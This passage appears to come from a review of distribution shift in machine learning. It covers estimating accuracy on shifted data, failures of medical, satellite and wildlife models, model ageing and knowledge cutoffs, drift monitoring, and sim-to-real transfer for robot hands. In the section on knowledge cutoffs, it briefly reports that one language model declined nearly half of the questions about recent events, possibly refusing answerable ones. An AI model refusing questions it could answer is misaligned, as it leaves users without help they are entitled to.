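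For example, suppose one pair of models agrees on 84.1% of familiar inputs and 72.6% of shifted ones, and another pair agrees on 97.7% and 93.3%. On the probit scale, the first pair's agreement rates are 1 and 0.6 and the second pair's are 2 and 1.5, so the line through these two points has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.3. A model with 93.3% accuracy on familiar inputs, which is 1.5 on this scale, should reach 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.05 on shifted ones, or about 85%.

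The method fails when models' accuracies in the original and new settings do not follow a linear trend, as on Camelyon17. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that Baek and colleagues do not consider it universal. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) reports that adapting the models first strengthens the linear trends in both accuracy and agreement, which may extend the method to more shifts.

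Refining these methods cannot remove the need for assumptions, as the earlier clinic example and the proof by Garg and colleagues showed. Changing the correct labels would not change the images, the model's confidence or its agreement with other models, so a method that uses only these would give the same accuracy estimate even if the model's true accuracy were different.

### ODP-Bench and confident mistakes

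Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten prediction methods on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and true performance, which is 1 if a method puts the models in the right order. On Waterbirds, CelebA (photographs of faces, labelled by hair colour) and CheXpert (chest X-rays), the shifted data consisted only of a group that models find especially hard, such as waterbirds on land or blond men. COTT, one of the ten, compares the model's predicted labels on the target with the true labels in the source data:

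| Dataset | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| CelebA | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| CheXpert | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

One of the ten methods exceeded 0.7 on Waterbirds, a different one did on CheXpert, and none did on CelebA. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the reason. Models trained with ERM learn to associate blond hair with women, so they classify blond men as not blond with high confidence.

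COTT's strongly negative values are probably also due to each of these groups containing a single class. When a model correctly labels every image in a group as a waterbird, its predicted labels differ greatly from the mix of labels in the source data, so COTT treats the model's best performance as a severe shift.

To isolate the effect of spurious correlations, Yu and colleagues took five methods that don't need a mixture of classes and tested them on PACS, one category at a time. The average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79, so these methods don't fail just because the data come from a single class. The comparison is imperfect because PACS also differs from the other three datasets in its images and its kind of shift, but it supports their view that the spurious correlations are largely responsible.

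Estimated accuracies can have a perfect rank correlation with true accuracies and still be far off. If a method overestimates every model's accuracy by 20 points, its estimates can be used to choose the best model but not to decide whether that model is safe to use.

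## Failures in hospitals, satellite imagery and wildlife monitoring

The surest way to find out whether a model works in a new setting is to test it on correctly labeled data from that setting. A retrospective study does this with existing records, such as old X-rays from another hospital. A prospective study follows new cases while the system is running, so it can also cover how staff take the images, receive the alerts and decide what to do. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of models that warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, notes that these models are normally evaluated retrospectively.

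### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran a retrospective test on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network in Indiana. They trained convolutional networks on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both.

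The measure of performance was the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
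| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both systems had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test, far above its AUC on either system alone, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data therefore come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays come from NIH. If we pair each X-ray showing pneumonia with each one that doesn't, a rule that ranks X-rays only by hospital puts the pneumonia case higher in 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of pairs. It ties in another 25%, which count half, so its AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

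A network can easily learn this rule. One trained to identify the hospital system was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was the small label that marks the patient's left or right side.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two systems and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both systems had the same rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the training hospitals. When one system's rate was about ten times the other's, the AUC rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

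The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. The model trained on both systems still had the highest AUC on Indiana's X-rays, so combining hospitals may not have done any harm. The danger is that a hospital might buy the model expecting an AUC of 0.931. Some of the drops may also come from labelling rather than from the images, because people labelled Indiana's X-rays by reading the reports, while NIH and Mount Sinai used two different language-processing programs.

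Networks trained to detect COVID-19 in X-rays had an even easier shortcut. Many early training sets took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined which parts of the images determined the networks' answers. The networks relied on confounding features, such as text markers near the edge of the X-ray, and failed in new hospitals.

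DeGrave and colleagues also warn that good results at another hospital don't prove that a model detects disease. If both hospitals use portable machines for their sickest patients, a model that recognises portable X-rays would pass the external test too.

More careful data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect whether a particular property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast, predicts the label. The networks detected both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain other shortcuts that the networks were not built to detect.

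Special training methods have been less helpful. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared ERM with methods such as IRM and group DRO on existing chest X-rays from four sites. None was consistently better than ERM, as on the general image datasets in DomainBed.

### Sepsis alerts and eye screening in use

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In a retrospective study from 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues checked its scores for 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18%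 of hospital stays but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external tests of this version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which is trained further on each hospital's past patients before use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it prospectively through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version sent the alerts, while the old one ran without sending any. AUC improved at every site, ranging from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one.

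The sites still differed a lot. In this table, the threshold is the score, out of 100, at which the new version finds 60% of the sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median length of stay, in days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

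If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have found fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The two systems with the shortest stays had the highest AUCs. Many of their patients probably had minor complaints and were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis, so the higher AUCs don't necessarily mean the model is better at difficult cases.

Most alerts were false at every site. Wong and colleagues counted each individual score above the threshold as correct if sepsis followed within four hours. By this measure, staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 such scores to find one correct warning. The researchers recommend that hospitals test the model locally and silence repeated alerts.

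These results leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The alerts could also have affected the labels, because the study's definition of sepsis requires a doctor to order a culture and give antibiotics, and an alert might prompt both. This effect was probably small, since sepsis rates changed little after the new version came into use.

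In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues reported on how 11 clinics in Thailand used Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease, after observing and interviewing the nurses who operated it. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted because the quality was too low. Some clinics could not darken the room enough for good photographs, and slow internet connections delayed the results. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean another journey. A test on old photographs would have missed these problems, and an accuracy figure for the accepted images would not have included these patients.

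### Larger models for tissue images

Many newer medical systems start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. In their retrospective study *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested 12 such models for tissue images, along with two ResNets. They kept each network fixed and trained a single layer on top to separate tumour or cancer from other tissue in four existing datasets.

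The first test altered the images with changes such as noise, different stain colours and rotation. At each strength, a search looked for the version that raised the model's loss most, which makes the test closer to an adversarial attack than to the random corruptions in ImageNet-C. Averaged over all strengths, the AUC was about 0.4 to 0.6 for noise, brightness and compression, 0.6 to 0.75 for stain changes, and 0.8 to 1.0 for blur, rotation, cropping and zoom. Noise may look more harmful partly because the search could use gradients to find damaging noise but had to try rotations at random.

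The second test imitated a new hospital by grouping images by similar features, rather than by actual hospital, and holding out one group at a time. Compared with a random split, the average AUC fell by 0.02 on one dataset and by 0.23 on another, PanNuke. The PanNuke figure exaggerates the effect, because its random split can put images from the same patient in both the training and test sets.

Most foundation models did better than the ResNets on both tests, but the benefit of size levelled off at around 300 to 600 million parameters, and models with over a billion did no better than medium-sized ones. Across models and datasets, the correlation between size and AUC on the held-out groups was only 0.22, which could be due to chance (p = 0.096).

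Yajnik and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize data quality over size. Their results support the part about size, but they did not vary data quality, and the 12 models also differ in architecture and training method. The comparison of COVID-19 datasets is more direct evidence that careful curation helps.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses PathoROB, a benchmark based on real differences between 34 medical centres, including staining, scanners, surgical techniques and laboratory protocols. For each image, PathoROB finds the images that a model represents most similarly and checks whether they share its tissue or cancer type, or only its hospital. If a tumour image's nearest neighbours are mostly healthy tissue from the same hospital, a classifier built on the model's features could easily learn to recognise the hospital, as the pneumonia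 detectors did.

### New cameras, hospitals and years in WILDS

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. All the tests are retrospective. Three of the datasets cover wildlife, tissue and satellite images:

| | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Name the animal species | Detect tumour in a small patch of tissue | Name the type of building or land use |
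| New in the test data | Cameras | Hospital | Years |
| Measure | Macro F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy in the worst region |
| Familiar data | 47.0 | 93.2% | 48.6% |
| Shifted data | 31.0 | 70.3% | 32.3% |

iWildCam has 203,029 photographs from 323 automatic cameras, and no camera appears in both the training and test sets. A new camera brings a different background, angle and lighting, and it sees a different mix of species. The F1 score combines the share of a species' photographs that the model finds with the share of its answers for that species that are correct. Macro F1 averages this over all species, so a rare leopard counts as much as a common deer.

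The tumour images in Camelyon17 are patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, one of them kept for testing. Earlier work on similar data suggests that staining is the main difference between hospitals. The 70.3% accuracy is an average over training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

In FMoW, models train on satellite images from before 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 onwards. Buildings and roads change over that time. The same five world regions appear in both sets, but Africa has far fewer images than the Americas. Koh and colleagues give an example in which accuracy is 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

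A model may do worse on new data simply because the data are harder, so the choice of comparison matters. For FMoW, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included recent images and tested both models on the same test set. The drop of 16.3 points therefore can't come from harder test images. For iWildCam, they compared performance on photographs from new cameras with performance on unused photographs from the training cameras. This is reasonable because they assigned a large number of cameras to the two sets at random. They made the same kind of comparison for Camelyon17, but there are only five hospitals, so the test hospital might happen to have more difficult images.

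Methods designed for distribution shift did not consistently improve on ERM. CORAL, which matches the average and covariance of a network's features across training sources, raised the iWildCam score from 31.0 to 32.8 but lowered accuracy on Camelyon17 from 70.3% to 59.5%. IRM and group DRO scored below ERM on all three datasets.

Koh and colleagues chose the WILDS datasets because models did much worse on the shifted data. They also examined real shifts that caused no appreciable drop in performance, including driving scenes from different places and Yelp reviews from different users and years. WILDS is therefore evidence that large drops occur in practice, but it can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

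### Foundation models for satellite images

The WILDS results come from older and smaller networks, so newer models pretrained on satellite images might do better. Doerksen and Kerner tested eight of these newer models on 11 tasks in *EarthShift* (2026). They paired familiar test data with data that differed in one of five ways, such as a new region, period or sensor. The test was again retrospective, but it used real shifts.

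The models did about 20% worse on the shifted data, whatever their size, architecture or training method. They were about as robust as general vision models and even models trained only on labelled data for the task. No model was best for every kind of shift. With full fine-tuning, each of the top three came first for one or two kinds.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether such models at least become less confident when they start to fail. They took 16 image encoders, some pretrained on satellite or aerial images and others on ordinary photographs, and trained a simple classifier on top of each. They then added simulated clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to test images at five strengths. The results below are averages over four classification datasets.

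On clear images, the two groups had almost the same accuracy (84.7% and 83.9%) and similarly small gaps between confidence and accuracy. Under medium cloud, the average accuracy of all 16 encoders fell from 84% to 34%, and under the heaviest cloud it fell to 15%. The heaviest cloud covers the whole image, so even a person might be unable to classify some of the pictures. A useful model should have low confidence in such cases, but nearly all of the encoders remained overconfident.

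The encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images were more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. On the two datasets where every encoder received the same colour images, their calibration error under medium cloud was 0.44, compared with 0.25 for the photograph-pretrained encoders. Calibration on clear images barely predicted which encoder would be best calibrated under cloud (rank correlation 0.07).

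A possible reason is that the satellite encoders' internal representations changed less when clouds or noise appeared, although they lost just as much of the information needed for the task. The classifier on top then receives nearly the same input as before and gives a similarly confident answer. In the earlier tests of CLIP and DINOv2, more stable embeddings went with higher accuracy, but an embedding can also be stable because the encoder is insensitive to the change in the image. Lehmann and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis, based on correlations across 15 encoders.

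Temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all of a model's confidences by one factor chosen on clear images, did not restore calibration, and neither did averaging several classifiers. A more elaborate probabilistic classifier roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Passing the least confident cases to a person did not solve the problem either, because many wrong answers had high confidence.

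### Causes that the fields share

Tissue scanners, satellite sensors and wildlife cameras all vary, and new equipment mainly changes how the inputs look. This is covariate shift if the labelling rule stays the same. Images also contain features specific to their site, such as the marker on an X-ray or the vegetation behind an animal. These features become shortcuts for predicting the label when label frequencies also differ between sites.

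Populations differ in how common each label is. Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate was almost 30 times NIH's, and wildlife cameras in different places photograph different proportions of species. If only these frequencies differed, this would be label shift, and a developer could correct for it. But Mount Sinai's patients were also 16 years older on average than NIH's, so their X-rays probably differed too.

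Labelling practice can change the rule a model is supposed to learn. Wong and colleagues suggest that the first sepsis model did poorly partly because its tests used labels that did not reflect clinical criteria. It may also have done poorly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often give antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so such a model may warn them of something they already know.

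Workflow problems don't fit any of the standard types of distribution shift. A bright room in a Thai clinic can prevent the model from returning a diagnosis, and repeated false alarms may lead staff to ignore a correct alarm. The satellite and wildlife studies start from finished datasets, so they can't reveal these problems.

### How far the field evidence can be trusted

Studies in hospitals reveal practical failures that tests on a fixed set of images and labels cannot, such as unsuitable thresholds and patients who never receive a result. But several things usually change at once, and Zech and colleagues say that they could not fully assess what else contributed to the differences between their hospitals. Their experiment with equalised pneumonia rates is valuable because it changed one factor while using real X-rays.

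Selective publication could exaggerate or understate these failures. A dramatic failure may be easier to publish than a model that works equally well everywhere, while a company or hospital may prefer to keep poor results private. The ten datasets in WILDS are known to be biased towards large drops in performance, but nobody knows how large the bias is in published hospital studies.

Prospective studies avoid some of these problems, but only the 2026 sepsis study and the Thai eye-screening study followed systems in use. The sepsis study lasted 2 to 18 months at each site, which may be too short to detect a gradual decline in performance. It also reports mostly averages, which can improve even when a model does worse for some groups of patients.

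## Models that age: measurements over time

A model can lose accuracy over the years even if it stays in the same hospital or country, because the data it receives change. Researchers measure this ageing by training a model on data up to some date and testing it on data from later periods. A drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show ageing, since the later data may be harder. Suppose a model scores 90% on data from its own period and 80% on data from two years later, while a model trained on recent data scores 83% on the same later test. Ageing accounts for only 3 of the 10 points lost, because even the up-to-date model scores 7 points below the original 90%.

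Time can change the inputs, the class proportions and the labelling rule together. In an election year, for example, new names appear in the news, a larger share of articles is about politics, and the correct answer to "Who is the president?" may change.

### Language models in 2021

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained one language model on text up to September 2017. They trained a control model on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019, and tested both models on other articles from those years. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

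| Test text | Control model | Older model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, public collection | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% |
| News, larger collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% |

The gap widened over the two test years, and it grew fastest for names and numbers. A model with 60% more parameters had lower perplexity overall but aged about as quickly. By the end of 2019, the smaller control model did better than the larger, older one.

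The control model's training text included articles published after some of the test articles, an advantage no deployed model could have. The gap therefore probably overstates what retraining would recover. The models had only 287 and 448 million parameters, so the finding about size may not hold for today's far larger models.

### Training on new text every month

A more recent benchmark covers a much longer period. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, used 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on one snapshot after another. To allow for some months being harder than others, they calculated

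R(i, j) = E(i, j) − E*(j)

Here E(i, j) is the log-perplexity on month j of a model trained on data up to month i, and E*(j) is the log-perplexity on the same month of a model trained on all the months together.

A model updated each month on half new and half old text roughly matched a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years, while using 2.6 times less computation. Models updated only on new text lost much of what they had learned from older web text.

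Old text did not always help, though. This table shows the average of R on months later than the training data, where 0.1 means a perplexity about 10% higher:

| Test text | Training on the new month only | Training on equal amounts from every month so far |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of PyTorch | 0.175 | 0.238 |
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 0.142 | 0.176 |
| Documentation of NumPy | 0.065 | 0.041 |
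| Answers to mathematics questions | 0.013 | −0.022 |

PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, dates from 2016, and much of the old text predates it. NumPy, a numerical library, dates from 1995, and old text about it is still useful. A model can therefore be badly out of date on one subject and nearly current on another. These tests measure how well a model predicts documentation and answers, not whether the code it writes works with current software.

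### Stated and effective knowledge cutoffs

Developers often publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective cutoff for each source of text as the date of the version that the model predicts best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles and looked for the month with the lowest perplexity. The training data of RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model predicted the versions from mid-2019 best.

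Cheng and colleagues could search RedPajama's training data for the reason. More than 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. New web crawls pick up many old copies of articles, and the programs that remove duplicates miss copies that differ slightly.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which the answers suddenly got worse. The answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, got worse after September 2023, although Pęzik and colleagues give its official cutoff as July 2024. For xAI's Grok-4, the detected date (late 2024) matched the official one. Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable, since GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021 and Grok-4 gave a date a year too early.

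Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on questions about events after February 2023, and worse again on questions about events after December 2024. Its official cutoff, January 2025, is close to only the second date. But the model declined to answer 47% of the questions about events between the two dates, and a model trained to be cautious may decline questions it could have answered.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that accuracy was lower for newer medical guidelines, falling roughly in a straight line by year, even well before the cutoff. The suggested reason is that newer guidelines appear less often in training text. But the questions differed from year to year, so harder questions may explain some of the decline. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small models on 18 facts that change regularly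 and found that they gave a mix of current and older answers that did not point to any single year.

### What retrieval and web search can repair

Retrieval gives a model relevant documents along with the question, and it works best when the only problem is a missing fact. Lazaridou and colleagues found that older and newer models answered questions about a news article equally well when given the article. The older model's perplexity on new words also fell from 695 at their first appearance in an article to 76 at their second, if the first was still in its context.

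In practice, the model has to find the right page and recognise it. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions whose answers change quickly. Web search raised accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 34.0% to 64.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 11.8% to 16.0% for the small Qwen3-8B. Everyday accuracy is probably higher, because the test includes questions that their writers revised until leading models failed.

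Hu and colleagues then examined the two best models' errors by rerunning each question with only the pages that contained the answer, and again with the other search results added. In the most common failure, a model answered correctly from the right pages alone but was misled when conflicting pages were added. Search results often include such pages. In *HoH* (2025), search engines had a nearly 50% chance of returning outdated information among the top five results, even when the search took dates into account. On the difficult time-related questions in *TEMPO* (2026), a Llama model scored 77.3 out of 100 without retrieval and lower with every retrieval system tested, though ideal documents raised its score to 80.5.

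Always choosing the newest page would not solve this. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) presents 312 questions about German law whose answers depend on the date. In one, set in February 2025, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction. The objection is valid because on 1 January the law stopped requiring a signed letter, but the same email would have been invalid in December. Web search helped unevenly and tended to favour newer law even when an older version applied. Restricting retrieval to the version in force on the date of the case worked much better.

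Search also can't help if the model never uses it. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 indirectly about lead levels in factory workers' blood, its answer used old American thresholds and omitted a stricter European limit from 2024. Nothing in such a question signals that the answer has changed. Similarly, a model writing code may call a function that a library has since replaced, without looking it up. Current documentation could correct that call, but probably not a general tendency to structure programs in older ways, which would take further training or explicit instructions to change.

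### Ageing in other predictors

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, measured ageing on six tasks with images, text and hospital records. The satellite images come from WILDS. The table compares ERM models on unused data from the training years with the same models on later data:

| Task | Training years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, from school yearbook portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% |
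| Land use, from satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| News category, from a headline | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Research field, from a paper's title | 53.8% | 45.9% |

None of the 13 training methods in the study was consistently better than ERM. Continuing to train a model on each new period raised accuracy on paper titles from 45.9% to 50.3%, but lowered it on satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%. As in WILDS, the researchers chose only datasets with clear drops in performance, so the table can't show how common ageing is.

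In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied forecasts of weather, flight delays, share prices and waiting times for hospital examinations. They applied four standard kinds of model to 32 datasets. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training on one year of data and testing after a random delay. They then divided the later mean squared error by the error at the time of training.

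The ratio rose with age in 91% of the combinations, in several ways:

- **Gradual decline:** the error rose slowly and steadily.
- **Abrupt decline:** one neural network predicted well for about a year, then its error rose steeply.
- **Increasing variability:** the typical error stayed moderate, but the gap between the best and worst cases widened.

Some errors also rose and fell with the seasons. A monthly average could hide the increasing variability, and a short trial could miss an abrupt decline.

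Vela and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier error rather than with a newly trained model, so some of the increase in error could be due to harder data. A fixed model always gives the same output for the same input, so its expected error can change only if the distribution of inputs and outcomes changes. Vela and colleagues nevertheless argue that ageing is separate from changes in the data, partly because a linear model stayed accurate on the same data where the neural network failed. A better explanation is that some models are much more sensitive than others to changes that are hard to see in the data.

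### A fixed schedule or a drift alarm

Retraining on a fixed schedule is simple but may come too late or when nothing has changed. A drift alarm instead triggers retraining when some measurement passes a threshold. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases a month and has a 5% error rate when newly trained. One team retrains it every six months. Another checks each month's labels, which arrive a month late, and retrains if the error rate has reached 8%. Assume that retraining always restores the 5% rate. These are the expected results over a year, ignoring chance variation:

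| What happens | Errors, schedule | Retrainings | Errors, alarm | Retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 600 | 1 | 600 | 0 |
| Error rate rises by one point a month | 900 | 1 | 810 | 2 |
| Error rate jumps to 20% in month 3 | 1,200 | 1 | 900 | 1 |

With the sudden jump, the second team learns of the problem at the end of month 4, while the first team keeps using the failing model until the end of month 6.

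The alarm's advantage depends on getting many labels quickly. If the team could label only 100 cases a month, an unchanged model would reach the 8% threshold by chance about one month in eight. If labels took six months to arrive, even the scheduled retraining after month 6 would not fix the jump, because it would use only labels from before the change.

An alarm that monitors only the inputs doesn't need to wait for labels. But if the correct labels changed while the inputs stayed the same, it would never go off, and the model would make 2,100 errors over the year. Accuracy estimates made without labels would also miss this kind of change. The alarm could also trigger retraining after a harmless change, such as a slightly brighter camera. A team could retrain on a schedule and use an alarm to catch sudden failures in between.

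### Predictions that change the outcomes

Even labels that arrive quickly can mislead when people act on a model's predictions. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would be readmitted without help. Nurses call all 100 and prevent 20 of the readmissions. The records then show that only 20 of the flagged patients returned, so the model's precision appears to have fallen from 40% to 20%. This drop might set off a drift alarm, even though the nurses' calls caused it and the model's predictions were as good as before.

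A model retrained on these records learns that patients like these have a low risk and may stop flagging them. If it does, they no longer get calls, and more of them return to hospital. Feedback can also make a model look more accurate than it is. For example, if a sepsis case is defined by the treatment given, an alert that prompts this treatment can be counted as correct even when the patient did not have sepsis.

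If the hospital records who received a call, it can account for the call's effect. Leaving a small random group without calls would give a cleaner comparison, but this is acceptable only if it does not deny patients care they need.

### Why past decline may not continue

A model's accuracy on newer data changes because equipment, laws, fashions and much else change, each at its own pace. On the yearbook portraits, models trained on pictures from before 1970 did better on those from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, although the later pictures were further in time from the training data. A curve fitted to the first few years of decline would have predicted worse results on the later pictures.

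A model's past accuracy also doesn't guarantee that it will stay accurate. Yao and colleagues cite a model that estimated flu rates from web searches remarkably well in 2008 but predicted twice the actual number of cases in 2013. In the German tenancy example, the correct answer changed overnight, so nobody could have predicted a model's errors in January from its accuracy in December.

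## From simulation to physical robots

A robot controller trained in a simulator faces a distribution shift the first time it runs on a physical machine. Researchers use simulators because reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions and learns from rewards, can need millions of attempts. On hardware, these attempts could take thousands of hours, and random movements can be dangerous. A simulator also provides exact labels automatically, such as the position of every object.

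The mismatch between simulator and hardware is called the reality gap. Rendered images lack some of the detail and noise of camera images. The simulator's values for mass and friction are slightly wrong, real motors respond late, and real sensors are noisy or briefly lose track of an object. Contact is especially hard to model because simulators often treat fingers and objects as rigid, though both deform slightly.

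In control, small errors can also grow, because each action affects the controller's next input. Suppose a robot hand is 1 mm off and each action makes the error 5% larger. After 100 actions, or about eight seconds at 12 actions a second, the hand is 13 cm off and in a position that may never have occurred in training. If each action instead made the error 5% smaller, it would shrink toward zero.

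### Randomizing the simulator

Domain randomization varies the simulator during training so that the real world falls within the range covered. Let ξ stand for the simulator's settings, such as friction, lighting and camera position, and L(θ; ξ) for the average loss of a controller with parameters θ under those settings. Training solves

minimize over θ: E over ξ ∼ p(ξ) of L(θ; ξ)

For reinforcement learning, the loss is the negative of the total reward. The distribution p(ξ) has to include reality but doesn't have to match it. Researchers choose p(ξ) themselves, so they know exactly what the training covered, which is rarely possible with photographs from the web. They can also remove one kind of variation, retrain, and measure the effect on a physical robot.

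*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) trained a network to locate geometric objects on a table from a single camera image. Every surface in the simulator had random colours, gradients or checkerboards, none of them meant to look real, and the lights, the camera and the other objects on the table also varied. On 480 real webcam images, the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using the network picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

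Accuracy fell considerably when training used fewer than 1,000 different textures. Leaving other objects out of the training scenes raised the error on real tables with such objects from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. But unrealistic textures aren't necessarily the best choice. *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) found high-quality material textures much more effective than computer-generated patterns for locating a cube in real scenes.

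### OpenAI's robot hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) extended the method from images to physics. Their policy, the network that chooses the actions, had to turn a block in a five-fingered hand to a series of requested orientations. During training, they varied masses between 50% and 150% of their standard values, friction between 70% and 130%, and the block's dimensions by up to 5%. They also added sensor noise, delays and small random pushes.

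In simulation, the policy achieved a median of 50 rotations in a row, the most a trial allowed. On the physical hand, the median was 13, and the ten trials ranged from 1 to 50. Policies trained without any randomization had a median of 0 on the hand, and those trained without randomized physics had a median of 2. Randomization also meant that learning the task took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with 3 years in a fixed simulator.

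Someone still had to choose the ranges by hand. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated this choice:

1. Start with one simulated environment based on measurements of the real hand.
2. Pick one setting, such as friction, and fix it at the top or bottom of its current range. Draw the other settings at random.
3. Run the policy and record how well it does.
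4. After enough runs, widen the range at that end if average performance is above an upper threshold, or narrow it if performance is below a lower one.

They tested the method on the block task, with 500 trials in simulation and 10 on the hand for each policy:

| Policy | Average rotations in simulation | Average rotations on the hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original result | 43.4 | 18.8 |
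| 2018 policy, tested again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

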